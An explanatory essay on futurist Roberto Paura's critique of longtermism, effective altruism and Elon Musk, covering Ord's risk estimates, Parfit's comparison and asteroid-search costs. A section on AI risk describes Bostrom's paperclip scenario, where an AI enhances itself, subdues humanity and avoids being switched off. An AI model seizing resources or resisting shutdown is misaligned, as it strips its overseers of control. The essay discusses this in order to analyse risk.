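# Roberto Paura on longtermism and effective altruism

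## Who is Roberto Paura, and what are longtermism and effective altruism?

Roberto Paura (born 1986) is an Italian science journalist and futurist. He founded the Italian Institute for the Future, a centre in Naples for futures studies, which explores possible, probable and preferable futures instead of predicting a single one. He also edits the institute's journal, *Futuri*, and writes long book reviews for the online magazine *Quaderni d'Altri Tempi*. In April 2023 he devoted much of one review to longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. He also touched on effective altruism, a movement and research programme whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to help others the most with given resources.

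Longtermism developed within effective altruism, largely among philosophers at Oxford. Paura, who explains science to general readers, came to it from outside. But he already worked professionally on long-term questions. His institute opened in 2013, about four years before the Oxford philosophers settled on the word "longtermism".

### Paura's career

Paura studied international relations and nuclear physics. In iGuzzini's *All possible futures* (2023), an interview for the Italian lighting manufacturer's website, he said he was finishing another degree, in history, and liked to avoid over-specialising. SZN's *Roberto Paura*, an undated biographical note from the marine research station in Naples, describes his earlier career. He had worked for Città della Scienza, the city's science centre, and as a science journalist for several outlets. When the note was written, he was a doctoral student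 at the University of Perugia, funded by Italy's national institute for nuclear physics, and edited a series of popular science books.

He has led the institute since it was founded. In September 2026, Radio Radicale's *Oggi Futuro* (2026), a programme about the future, hosted him as president of the Fondazione Italian Institute for the Future to discuss "deep time" and the trap of the present. The Millennium Project's *Futures Studies Conference 2025 in Italy* (2025) described the foundation as "newly formed" in September 2025.

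The Edgeryders profile *Italian Institute for the Future* describes the institute as the first Italian centre for futures studies and says it aims to improve public debate about coming challenges and the long-term strategies they need. The institute produces scenarios and forecasts and holds talks and workshops. Its work extends beyond technology. For example, a research group on its *Center for European Futures* page calls for papers on the European Union and the international system for a special issue of *Futuri*. The 2025 Naples conference had more than a hundred speakers, and its theme, "Closed Future / Open Futures", contrasted deterministic visions of the future with plural ones. In June 2026, Paura took part in a public conversation at a castle above Bolzano about how people's relationship with the future had changed over the past decade, according to Eurac Research's *Futures Summit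 South Tyrol 2026* (2026).

Paura told iGuzzini that he considers himself a "techno-realist", though not a Luddite. Techno-optimists, he said, believe that technology will in the long run solve all of humanity's problems and perhaps even bring immortality. Techno-realists distrust that rhetoric and object to the concentration of power in the big technology companies, whose visions of the future have become dominant.

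### What he has written

In the earliest relevant text, the English-language journal article *Singularity believers and the new utopia of transhumanism*, Paura (2016) examined the movement to use technology to extend human life radically and enhance the body, in some versions until minds can move onto computers. He argued that transhumanism is a new utopia and arguably a new religion. The "singularity", the moment when machines overtake human intelligence and history becomes unpredictable, plays the same role in it as the end times in Christianity. He drew partly on his own survey of the three main Italian transhumanist groups. Three quarters of respondents agreed that religions are the main obstacle to technical and scientific development, yet 68 per cent expected science to find a way to prevent biological death within their lifetimes, and 59 per cent favoured freezing their body or brain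 at death. Paura considered these expectations dogmas of faith because most scientists are deeply sceptical of them.

The article doesn't mention longtermism or effective altruism, and its verdict on transhumanists is not a verdict on longtermists. It shares one figure with the later debate, the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He appears in the article as a theorist of transhumanism, and seven years later Paura presented him as longtermism's leading ideologue.

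Paura next wrote a review essay for *Quaderni d'Altri Tempi* on two books that appeared in Italian in 2019, one by the British astronomer Martin Rees and the other by the historians Christophe Bonneuil and Jean-Baptiste Fressoz. He titled it *Interpretare il futuro?* and added, still in the title, that interpreting the future is not enough and that it has to be transformed. Paura (2022) then told the history of forecasting in a book for general readers, *Occupare il futuro* ("Occupying the future"), from the dream of a science through which people could know future events as historians know past ones to the scenarios that futurologists have drawn up for global risks.

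The central text is *Il problema con Elon Musk e con il lungotermismo* ("The problem with Elon Musk and with longtermism"), a review essay of 18 April 2023 on a critical book about Musk by the journalist Fabio Chiusi. Two more of Paura's review essays cover books from 2025. *La grande (dis)illusione tra IA e Next Big Thing* discusses two volumes on artificial intelligence, and *Gli ambigui utopisti dello Stato mondiale* discusses a collection on the idea of a world state.

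Most of these texts are reviews, so it can be hard to tell what Paura himself believes. He summarises other people's arguments and quotes them at length, sometimes endorsing them with a word or two ("correctly", "explains well") and sometimes moving on without comment. A sentence in one of his essays may be his own view, a view of Chiusi's that he endorses, or a position he is only describing.

### Effective altruism

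The Scottish philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, gave its most careful definition in *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019). He defines effective altruism partly as a research project that uses evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given unit of resources, and partly as the practice of using the findings to try to improve the world. "Good" here means, at least provisionally, everyone's wellbeing, with no extra weight for people who are near or familiar.

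In its early years, effective altruism mostly meant comparing charities. A donor with a thousand euros can ask how much illness the money would prevent if spent on mosquito nets or given to a hospital at home. The answers often differ by a large factor, and effective altruists think donors should use that difference to decide where to give. The same method led some of them to focus on the welfare of farm animals and others on the risk of human extinction.

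MacAskill's definition deliberately does not say how much anyone must give, and it does not commit anyone to utilitarianism, the doctrine that the right act is always the one that produces the most total wellbeing. An effective altruist can believe that some ways of doing good are forbidden because they violate rights. Critics tend to see little difference between effective altruism and utilitarianism, since people who set out to maximise wellbeing impartially reason much as utilitarians would. One of these critics, Chiusi, takes it for granted in a passage that Paura quotes that the movement's principle is utilitarian.

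### Longtermism and existential risk

The definition of effective altruism doesn't specify when the people who benefit live. Longtermists think that when a person lives should not affect how much they matter. MacAskill based his case for longtermism in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) on three premises: future people count, there could be a great many of them, and we can make their lives better.

He defends the first with the example of a hiker who drops a glass bottle on a path and leaves the pieces there. If a child later cuts herself on them, the hiker has done something wrong, and it hardly matters whether that happens next week or in a hundred years.

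He supports the second with arithmetic. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, and *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000. If the population stayed near eight billion for the remaining 700,000 years, with lifespans a little above seventy, about 80 trillion people would still be to come, some ten thousand for every person alive now. MacAskill offers this figure as an illustration, not a forecast. Humanity could die out much sooner or last far longer.

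Most of the dispute is about the third premise. The effects of nearly everything people do fade or become impossible to trace within a few generations, and if nobody can predictably improve the future, thinking about it doesn't help much in deciding what to do, however many people it contains. MacAskill replies that a few kinds of event have lasting effects. Extinction is permanent, and a set of values might persist for a very long time if a powerful enough society locked it in.

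From these premises, MacAskill draws the moderate conclusion that improving the long-term future is one of several key moral priorities of our time. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), he and the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves defend a stronger view. They argue that in the most important decisions people face today, the best options are near-best for the far future and do most of their good there, and that people ought to choose accordingly. A moderate longtermist can consistently give most of her money to people who are poor now, but a strong longtermist would need a special reason to do so.

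The stronger argument relies on expected value, which is the size of a benefit multiplied by the probability of getting it. If a project reduces by one in a billion the chance that MacAskill's 80 trillion future people will never exist, it is worth 80,000 lives in expectation, more than most charities could hope to save with a large budget. Anyone who accepts this calculation will find it hard to keep the present as the top priority.

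One can object to this argument in at least two ways. The first is to doubt that tiny probabilities, which nobody can estimate with any confidence, should guide decisions just because the stakes are enormous. Greaves and MacAskill take this worry seriously and regard it as one of the harder ones for their view. The second is to deny that people who are never born have lost anything. If an act is bad only when it is bad for someone, extinction would be terrible for those who die in it, but the trillions of people who would never be born add nothing to the loss.

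Paura does not separate the two versions, and his summary is close to the strong one. In it, longtermists believe that future generations matter as much as people alive today. They conclude that humanity's fundamental moral aim must be to secure the survival of "human potential" over the long term, so safeguarding the species should come first on any political agenda. Paura's essay does not mention that MacAskill's book argues for a more modest version.

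The species needs safeguarding from existential risks, which Bostrom defined in *Existential Risks* (2002) as risks whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, writes in *The Precipice* (2020) of the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, in which he includes an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and an inescapable tyranny. Both definitions require the loss to be permanent, so even a war that killed half of humanity would not count as an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt. Paura describes existential risks more loosely, as those that could lead to the collapse of technological civilisation or even to extinction, and doesn't say whether the collapse has to last.

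### How the ideas reached Italy

Italian readers encountered these ideas piecemeal. The publisher Bollati Boringhieri released Bostrom's book on superintelligence (artificial intelligence that far exceeds human abilities in almost every field) and later Chiusi's attack on Musk. Members of the Italian effective altruism community translated introductory texts from the movement. Paura cited the English editions of MacAskill's and Ord's books, which he treats as longtermism's two basic texts.

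Italian writers have not settled on one word for longtermism, and use three forms with the same meaning. Paura writes *lungotermismo*, shortened from *lungo termine* ("long term"). Chiusi prefers *longtermismo*, the English word with an Italian ending, which Paura calls a hybrid. The third form, *lungoterminismo*, keeps the whole of *termine*. *Nel lungo periodo* (2024), an article in the regional newspaper Il Piccolo, uses *lungotermismo* in its subtitle and *lungoterminismo* a few lines later.

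The movement was in trouble by the time most Italians could have come across any of them. Its most famous donor had been Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the crypto exchange FTX. His Future Fund paid for longtermist projects, and MacAskill advised it. FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, with billions of dollars of customers' money missing. The fund's staff and MacAskill resigned that week, and a New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

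Hostile Italian coverage followed. In March 2023, a piece by the journalist Andrea Daniele Signorelli in the magazine *Il Tascabile* called longtermism Silicon Valley's new fanatical utopia in its title, and Paura quotes his description of it as a "millenarian sect". MOW's *Ok, ma che caz*o è il lungotermismo*, an undated popular explainer, promises to show why the idea that won over Silicon Valley's billionaires is a con. Il Piccolo is calmer in tone, but it also associates longtermism with Silicon Valley elites, and it opens with the economist John Maynard Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead, which it presents as practical good sense. Paura had used the same line as a heading a year earlier, with a question mark after it.

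Not all of this hostility came from the collapse of FTX, though the dates fit. The harshest phrase in circulation was older than the bankruptcy. The philosopher Émile Torres had called longtermism the world's most dangerous secular creed in the magazine *Aeon* in October 2021, and Paura quotes that too. His own essay came out five months after the collapse but mentions neither FTX nor Bankman-Fried, and the billionaire he worries about is Elon Musk.

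## What does Paura accept and reject in longtermism and effective altruism?

Paura accepts that people alive today should care about future generations and prepare for disasters that may never happen. He rejects the belief that engineers and billionaires can decide the future for everyone else, and he objects to the priorities he thinks longtermism leads to. His April 2023 essay explains what effective altruism is in one sentence, about half of which is a quotation.

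### What sets Musk apart

Paura starts with Musk's appeal in 2015, when the journalist Ashlee Vance published a biography of him. Musk was a welcome change from technology executives who were getting rich from smartphones and personal data. He talked about electric cars, reusable rockets and colonies on Mars, and people who had grown up on science fiction recognised their own idea of the future. Musk later spread conspiracy theories about pandemic lockdowns and then bought Twitter, which he had accused of enforcing political correctness. Paura concludes that Musk cares less about the future than about his own vision of it, which he intends to impose whatever the consequences.

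Paura describes that vision using Chiusi's book, *L'uomo che vuole risolvere il futuro* ("The man who wants to solve the future"). Chiusi classes Musk's thinking as technological solutionism, the writer Evgeny Morozov's term for treating social and political problems as technical ones that engineers can solve. Paura quotes Chiusi's claim that solutionists treat the future as another human problem "reducible to calculation, probability and mathematical axioms". He agrees with this diagnosis and adds that people who think this way come to see politics as an obstacle to progress. He traces the attitude to Ayn Rand, the novelist of radical free-market individualism, whom many in Silicon Valley admire.

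Solutionism doesn't distinguish Musk from Jeff Bezos or Mark Zuckerberg, though. If it were the whole problem, Paura writes, Musk would be just one more captain of industry. He credits Chiusi's book with showing that longtermism makes Musk different. There is good evidence that Musk likes the idea, which he has called "a close match for my philosophy", as Torres quotes in Truthdig's *'Before It's Too Late, Buddy'* (2023). But he isn't the only technology magnate longtermism describes. Torres had already used it to explain the views of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, in Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (2021).

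### Does a risk to everyone always come first?

The most specific criticism Paura himself makes of longtermism is that it always puts reducing a risk that could kill 100 per cent of humanity ahead of reducing one that could kill 99 per cent. He calls this its "most problematic corollary" and thinks MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* expresses it well.

The comparison comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit. At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he asked readers to consider peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He then asked whether the difference is greater between peace and the first war or between the two wars. He expected most people to choose the difference between peace and the first war, according to Future of Life Institute's *The psychology of existential risk* (2019), but he thought the difference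 between the two wars was much greater. Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk* explains that this judgement depends on the surviving 1 per cent eventually rebuilding civilisation.

If there would be 80 trillion future people, MacAskill's illustrative figure, a war that killed everyone would end about 8 billion present lives and prevent all 80 trillion future ones. A war that killed 99 per cent of people, followed by a full recovery, would end about 7.9 billion lives, so the first loss is roughly ten thousand times the second.

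But Parfit was comparing how bad the outcomes would be if they happened. Someone deciding which risk to work on also has to consider how likely each one is and how much a given effort would reduce it. If the 99 per cent catastrophe were twenty thousand times more likely than extinction and equally easy to prevent, it would take priority even on these figures. The gap also shrinks if the survivors might never rebuild. If the chance of that were one in ten, the expected loss from the smaller catastrophe would be about 8 trillion lives, and extinction would be only ten times worse.

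Recovery may also be less complete than Parfit assumed. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective* describes a result from standard population models, in which the number of children people have depends on how much capital each worker has. Suppose a catastrophe destroys 99 per cent of people and 99 per cent of capital. Each survivor then has as much capital as before, so the population grows at its old rate from a hundredth of its old size and remains a hundredth of what it would have been. The catastrophe therefore prevents about 99 per cent of future lives, almost as many as extinction would prevent. The result would change if land were scarce, because each survivor would have more of it, but it shows that Parfit's ranking depends on an assumption about how populations recover.

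MacAskill does not state the rule that Paura finds in his book. He does think the absence of future generations would be a great moral loss, but he compares problems by how much is at stake, how long the effects would last and whether they would have happened anyway. He devotes two chapters to changing and locking in values and one to extinction. In another chapter, on the collapse of civilisation, he gives a longtermist reason for leaving coal in the ground: survivors of a catastrophe might need it to industrialise again.

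Bostrom came closer to Paura's corollary in *Existential Risks*, where he proposed, as a rule of thumb, maximising the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. Because the rule is about probabilities, anyone who follows it has to put a likely existential risk ahead of an unlikely one.

Paura partly withdraws the criticism. He writes that "in reality these conclusions are not so clear-cut" and notes that MacAskill discusses the benefits of decarbonisation at length and that Ord gives climate change a much higher probability than an asteroid impact.

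### Asteroids and climate change in Ord's estimates

Paura illustrates the corollary with an odd scale of priorities that ranks climate change below asteroids because only an asteroid seems capable of wiping out the species. He then cites Ord's estimates for this century, which are 1 in 150 million for an extinction-level impact and 1 in 1,000 for an existential catastrophe from climate change. (Ord's estimate for unaligned AI is higher than either, at 1 in 10.) On these numbers, the climate risk is 150,000 times the asteroid risk, which would reverse the ranking Paura describes.

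The two figures don't measure the same thing, however. Ord gives several estimates for impacts in *The Precipice*, and Paura chose the smallest.

| Event in the next hundred years | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| An asteroid 10 km or more across hits Earth | 1 in 150 million |
| An asteroid 1 to 10 km across hits Earth | 1 in 120,000 |
| An asteroid or comet of any size causes an existential catastrophe | 1 in 1 million |
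| Climate change causes an existential catastrophe | 1 in 1,000 |

Works in Progress' *Asteroid spotting* (2021) makes clear that the figure of 1 in 150 million covers only asteroids about as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs. It is also the chance of a collision, which some people might survive. The fair comparison is between the last two rows, where climate change is a thousand times more likely than an impact to destroy humanity's long-term potential.

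That ratio is rough. Ord warns that each of his existential risk estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. If both were off by that much in opposite directions, the ratio could be as low as about 110 or as high as 9,000, so climate change would still be by far the larger risk. MichaelA (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, found Ord's factor-of-three margin surprisingly narrow for such a subject.

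The climate figure is less certain than the asteroid figure. Astronomers have counted the large asteroids, but nobody has shown that even extreme warming would kill everyone. *Summary of The Precipice* explains that researchers have largely neglected the extreme climate scenarios. Ord doesn't treat a risk as negligible just because the evidence is missing, so his estimate of 1 in 1,000 partly reflects that ignorance.

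Neither number is enough to decide what to work on. MichaelA points out that Ord's estimates measure the size of a problem, not how much anyone can do about it or how many people are already trying. Asteroids show how much these other factors matter. Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects*, a report for Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, divided the cost of past searches by the product of three numbers: the chance of an impact, the number of deaths it would cause, and the chance that early warning would prevent them.

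For asteroids of 1 to 10 km, Newberry assumed that the chance of an impact in a century was 1 in 5,000 before the searches. He put the expected deaths from an impact at 1.9 billion and the chance of averting them at 1 in 20. With about $600 million spent, each life saved cost around $31,600. For asteroids of 10 km or more, he put the chance of an impact at 1 in 1.5 million and assumed that an impact had at least a 1 per cent chance of ending a future of 100 trillion lives. The cost per life saved was then $18,000, which is lower than for the smaller asteroids, but by less than a factor of two. If humanity spread through the solar system, the same calculation would give some 500 million future lives saved per dollar.

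Newberry's estimates for further searching are just as sensitive to the assumed chance of extinction. He puts the cost per life saved at about $75,000 for the smaller asteroids and just under $1,800 for the larger ones, but for the larger ones he assumes that every impact would end humanity. If he had assumed a 1 per cent chance, as he did for the earlier searches, the cost for the larger asteroids would be about $180,000 per life, and searching for the smaller ones would be the better value.

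Even people who worry about extinction can treat asteroids as a low priority. MacAskill writes in Big Think that astronomers have found more than 98 per cent of the asteroids large enough to threaten extinction and that the estimated risk has fallen a hundredfold. An article in Works in Progress concludes that governments probably shouldn't do more. Any technology that could push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it, and a deliberate impact might be more likely than a natural one.

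### Mars, climate and effective altruism

Paura says there is "no doubt" that Musk cares more about colonising Mars, as a spare planet in case something goes wrong on Earth, than about supporting governments' efforts to move away from fossil fuels. He attributes this to longtermism. He adds that, from a longtermist point of view, it makes more sense to invest in reaching Mars, and so in the billions of people who could be born as a result, than in fighting climate change. He doesn't attribute either claim to Chiusi.

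The dates are a problem for the claim about Musk's motives. Paura quotes Musk on the importance of a self-sustaining base on Mars, but the quote comes from the 2015 biography, and MacAskill didn't propose the word "longtermism" until two years later. Musk may have picked up similar ideas from Bostrom's earlier work, but he could also have wanted to go to Mars first and found a philosophy that suited him afterwards.

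The general claim is wrong about the movement's leading figures. In a later interview, *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk suggested that effective altruism had gone from a "bed-net phase" to an "occupy Mars" phase. MacAskill replied that he knew of no effective altruist who thought settling Mars should be a priority, and he called the arguments for a backup civilisation there "very bad". He said a refuge on the seabed, underground or in Antarctica would be cheaper and far more hospitable. He added that humanity would have to survive more existential risks before it had the technology for a self-sustaining colony, and by then it would probably be safe anyway.

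Longtermists' practical recommendations fit this. In 2020, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which MacAskill co-founded, recommended seven problems to work on. In MichaelA's list of them, extreme climate risks came fourth, after artificial intelligence, biological catastrophes and nuclear security, and Mars did not appear. MacAskill recommended Giving What We Can, which he also co-founded, to donors. It directs money to charities working on global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

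Paura is more accurate about the low priority given to climate change. When Munk asked MacAskill to rank four global risks, he put AI first, then pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. He said that global emissions are levelling off and that the near-worst scenarios he had feared five years earlier look increasingly unlikely, unless AI drives an enormous rise in energy use. He still expects two or perhaps three degrees of warming, which he calls damaging. He also estimates that climate philanthropy receives about $10 billion a year, and AI philanthropy perhaps a thirtieth or a hundredth of that. None of these reasons involves Mars or a rule about extinction. People who expect to live through three degrees of warming may well want to dispute the ranking, but they would have to challenge MacAskill's estimates of risk and funding, which Paura doesn't discuss.

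In a sentence from the same passage, Paura describes effective altruism as a current of moral philosophy that "seems very much in vogue" among techno-solutionist billionaires. The rest of the sentence is Chiusi's summary, which resembles MacAskill's definition, except that Chiusi measures good per unit of money donated and calls the principle utilitarian.

The part about money is fair, since MacAskill told Mounk that the best charities can save a life for a few thousand dollars, while the American government will normally spend millions to save one. The label "utilitarian" is more doubtful, given how MacAskill defines the movement. The billionaires' enthusiasm is not evidence for or against the method. Paura's essay doesn't mention malaria nets or farm animals, so we can't tell from it whether he objects to comparing charities by their results. Someone who distrusts solutionism might well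 distrust such comparisons too, but Paura doesn't make that argument.

### Is longtermism a sect?

After setting out the doctrine, Paura quotes Signorelli's phrase "millenarian sect" and Torres's equally harsh verdict. He concludes that Musk is the guru of a dangerous cult because of his vision of the future, not his politics. This sounds like agreement with Signorelli and Torres only when read alone, because Paura immediately adds that there are different ways of talking about the long term, and the rest of the essay mostly defends the better ones.

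Paura begins with the science fiction of Isaac Asimov and Iain Banks, which Chiusi counts among Musk's influences. In Asimov's *Foundation* novels, scientists try to preserve human knowledge through the fall of a galactic empire, and in Banks's Culture series, artificial intelligence serves people who no longer lack anything. Paura sees value in both ideas. He says Asimov and Banks were left-wing progressives who would have been horrified by Musk, and he contrasts their thinking with the libertarian transhumanism that Musk also draws on.

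Torres thinks longtermism itself is dangerous. If nothing matters more than fulfilling humanity's potential over the very long run, a disaster humanity recovers from will look like a small setback, and longtermists will neglect climate change and poverty. Believers might also use the size of the stakes to justify almost anything. Torres wrote in Truthdig that the family of ideologies that includes longtermism has everything needed to "justify" extreme measures in the eyes of true believers, and that by 2023 this worry was no longer hypothetical.

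Longtermists reply that Torres confuses concern for the long-term future with the desire for a technological utopia of immense populations spread across space. Some early longtermists did write about such a utopia with enthusiasm, but people can care about future generations without wanting it. Longtermists add that whether climate change is an existential risk depends on the definition of the term and on the evidence, and that a longtermist can answer either way. They also say that longtermism doesn't require anyone to ignore lesser disasters. It would do so only if the money spent on those disasters were needed to secure the long-term future, which nobody is in a position to know.

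Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru have since grouped longtermism with transhumanism and other beliefs popular in Silicon Valley under the acronym "TESCREAL". In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label explains anything about the people it covers.

The reply is convincing about what longtermism implies but less so about what it may encourage. Anyone who believes that trillions of lives are at stake has a strong motive to excuse harm done now, and the only protection is a separate moral limit on what people may do for the sake of a good outcome. MacAskill accepts such a limit. He told Mounk that people shouldn't do things that are seriously unethical by ordinary standards, even to earn money for good causes. People can admire longtermism without sharing that view, and Musk's approval of it is not evidence that he does.

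Italian critics have remained interested in longtermism. *Silicon Valley*, a page in Quaderni d'Altri Tempi, the magazine that published Paura's essay, calls longtermism an "ambiguous ideology" and pairs the Italian edition of MacAskill's book with Irene Doda's hostile pamphlet *L'utopia dei miliardari* ("The billionaires' utopia"). Genova University Press' *Pubblicato il libro 'Altruismo efficace e lungotermismo'* announces the publication of an academic collection and describes it as a set of critical perspectives.

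Paura argues that if critics treat all talk of the long term as the creed of Musk's sect, they will reject good ideas along with bad ones. They would also discredit people like Martin Rees, who writes about both AI and environmental damage and has long warned of the limits of science and the dangers of unregulated technology. Paura even shares Musk's worry about falling birth rates. Chiusi thinks this worry can easily lead to opposing abortion, and Paura answers that the worry still has some basis.

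Paura concludes that the problem is less Musk than the rest of us, who have left him free to define how people talk about the long-term future. If that continues, Paura warns, techno-solutionists will design futures to suit rich, white, Western men, and everyone else will have no workable alternative to the present.

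## Does Paura agree that AI risk should come first?

Paura has never argued that AI risk should come first. He has taken the danger seriously since at least 2017, but he reports the longtermists' ranking without endorsing it. By 2025 he was more worried that AI would be used to replace people.

### Why longtermists rank AI so high

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimates a 1 in 10 chance that unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human values) will cause an existential catastrophe this century. That is 100 times his estimate for climate change and more than half of his total for all existential risks, which is 1 in 6.

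Ord starts from what he takes to be the general view of experts, that there is about a 1 in 2 chance that AI systems able to outperform people at almost every task will arrive within the century. His estimate of 1 in 10 then implies about a 1 in 5 chance that such systems would cause a catastrophe if they arrived. He takes that possibility seriously because humans control the planet's future through their intelligence, and nobody yet knows how to ensure that a more capable system would share human aims. People who lost control to such a system might never get it back.

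Many researchers would choose a lower number than one in five. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. Using 5 per cent in Ord's calculation lowers his estimate of the risk to 1 in 40, which is still 25 times his climate figure.

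### The paperclip maximiser

Paura's *In cerca del fantasma dentro la macchina* ("In search of the ghost inside the machine"), an October 2017 essay, is mostly about robots in fiction and in laboratories. Near the end he explains a scenario that Bostrom proposed in 2003. Someone orders an AI to make as many paperclips as possible in a factory, with no other rule limiting the order. The AI makes itself more intelligent to find better methods until it becomes a superintelligence, then subdues humanity and converts all the matter on Earth into paperclips. Paura introduces the idea through *Universal Paperclips*, a game by Frank Lantz in which the player automates a factory, buys more machines with stock market profits and ends up fighting interstellar wars over raw material.

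Paura writes that the scenario "seems plausible" because everything suggests that intelligences different from ours will have different goals and values. He rejects the objection that a machine clever enough to do this would see how much harm it was doing, because that assumes an AI would think as we do. He adds a variant of his own, in which an AI built to solve problems in theoretical physics turns the planet into a particle accelerator to test its theories.

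Paura gives Bostrom's argument more assumptions than it needs. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so becoming more intelligent gives an AI no reason to start caring about people. He also argued that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off. The paperclip AI pursues the goal its owners gave it much further than they wanted. It doesn't have to develop alien values or be sentient, although Paura describes it as "vaguely" sentient.

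Paura is wary of fears that give AI human motives. That summer, newspapers had reported that two Facebook chatbots had drifted from English into a private language, and some readers suspected a plot. Paura thinks such readiness to see human intentions in an algorithm shows how much magical thinking survives in supposedly rational minds. Robots in films rebel for human reasons, to survive or to rule. He expects future AI to be so much stranger that methods from the search for extraterrestrial life might help us more than Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person.

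Paura doesn't rank the danger from AI against others or estimate its probability. He also writes in the same essay that some economists and sociologists worry most about automation, which could leave people without work or income.

### Rees's warnings and the blame on capitalism

In his September 2019 review essay, Paura reports Martin Rees's fears that new technology could bring eugenics, bioterrorism, mass unemployment, a superintelligence capable of ending human life, and scientific experiments that get out of control. Rees wants governments to revise the precautionary principle and regulate research firmly. Otherwise, as Paura summarises him, scientists without a code of ethics will produce another Manhattan Project and another permanent threat to humanity.

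The warning about superintelligence comes from Rees. Paura himself concludes that "turbocapitalism" is the real culprit behind the destruction of the environment, growing inequality, the weakening of global ethics and the existential risks of technology.

That cause is compatible with Bostrom's scenario, in which the AI makes a commercial product, paperclips. A company racing its competitors has a reason to release an AI before anyone has worked out how to control it. But capitalism can't be the whole explanation. The Manhattan Project was a wartime government programme, and an AI with a badly chosen goal would be just as dangerous in a public laboratory. Anyone who accepts the 2017 argument would still have a technical problem to solve after changing the economic system, and Paura doesn't discuss that problem in 2019.

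### Chiusi's charge against Musk

In the April 2023 essay on Musk, Paura reports Ord's 1 in 10 estimate of the risk from AI and describes Musk as one of the main supporters of the belief that AI is the greatest risk. Musk had warned about superintelligence early, helped to found OpenAI and given tens of millions to research centres such as the Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce extreme risks from technology. Paura asks what is wrong with this and says Chiusi "explains it well".

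Chiusi complains that Musk makes one exception to his libertarian politics by calling for rules on AI, but stays out of efforts to make them. He took no part in the debate on the European Union's AI law, then still a bill, and ignored civil society campaigns against discrimination by algorithms and against biometric surveillance, such as tracking people with facial recognition. Instead he focused on vague statements of moral principle like the Asilomar Principles, a list from a 2017 Future of Life Institute conference. Chiusi says that Musk helped write them and that they are steeped in longtermism.

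This is a reasonable criticism of Musk, since a person who says that AI needs regulation should care about the most important regulation under discussion. It has much less bearing on AI risk, because Musk could neglect discrimination and still be right about superintelligence. It also doesn't apply easily to others who share his worry. The Future of Life Institute lobbied in Brussels to bring general-purpose AI systems under the European law. In March 2023 it also published an open letter, which Musk signed, calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The pause may have been a bad idea, but it was a specific demand. Paura's essay appeared less than a month later and doesn't mention it.

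### Paura's condition

Later in the essay Paura defends the study of AI risk against critics who see it only as a billionaire's obsession. He writes that superintelligence "is not around the corner and perhaps never will be", but asks whether considering the risks of future AI is necessarily bad if present problems aren't neglected as a result. He compares considering these risks to preparing for an asteroid. He also recalls that people dismissed Bill Gates's warnings about a pandemic as alarmism, as they did the Club of Rome's argument in the early 1970s that endless economic growth would damage the biosphere.

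These precedents are a good reason to listen to warnings that sound far-fetched, but they don't help much in deciding which to act on first, because people tend to remember the warnings that came true.

His doubt about whether superintelligence will ever exist also does less to lower the priority of AI risk than it seems to. Suppose someone gives superintelligence only a 1 in 50 chance of arriving this century and keeps Ord's one in five chance of disaster if it does. The risk is then 1 in 250, four times Ord's climate figure. On these numbers, AI would rank below climate change only if the chance of superintelligence arriving were below 1 in 200. Paura doesn't offer a number, and his "perhaps never" could mean a chance above or below that threshold.

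The condition about present problems matters more. Putting AI risk first means that when money or parliamentary time is short, it goes to AI before other problems. Paura accepts work on future AI only if nothing else suffers, which implies that present problems should take priority when the two compete. He doesn't draw this conclusion himself, and it is in tension with his complaint in the same essay that people pay too little attention to the future. But this implied rejection of the longtermists' ranking is the closest he comes to addressing it.

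### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

Soon after Paura wrote, a public dispute began over whether the condition holds in practice. In June 2023 *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper from May 2024, is partly a reply to it. By then the White House and Downing Street were discussing existential risk, and critics thought it was getting too much attention.

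Hoes and Gilardi tested part of the critics' claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. One group saw five news headlines, with opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group saw headlines about AI's immediate harms, a third saw headlines about its benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten the real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

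| Study | Date in 2024 | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 February | 3,000 in the US |
| 2 | 21 May | 1,500 in the US and 1,500 in the UK |
| 3 | 13 June | 4,800 in the US |

The extinction headlines slightly raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 in the first study and 0.12 in the third, whereas they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms. The 0.12 rise was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. In every group of the third study, including the people who had just read about extinction, participants thought AI was both more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones and more likely to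 cause them.

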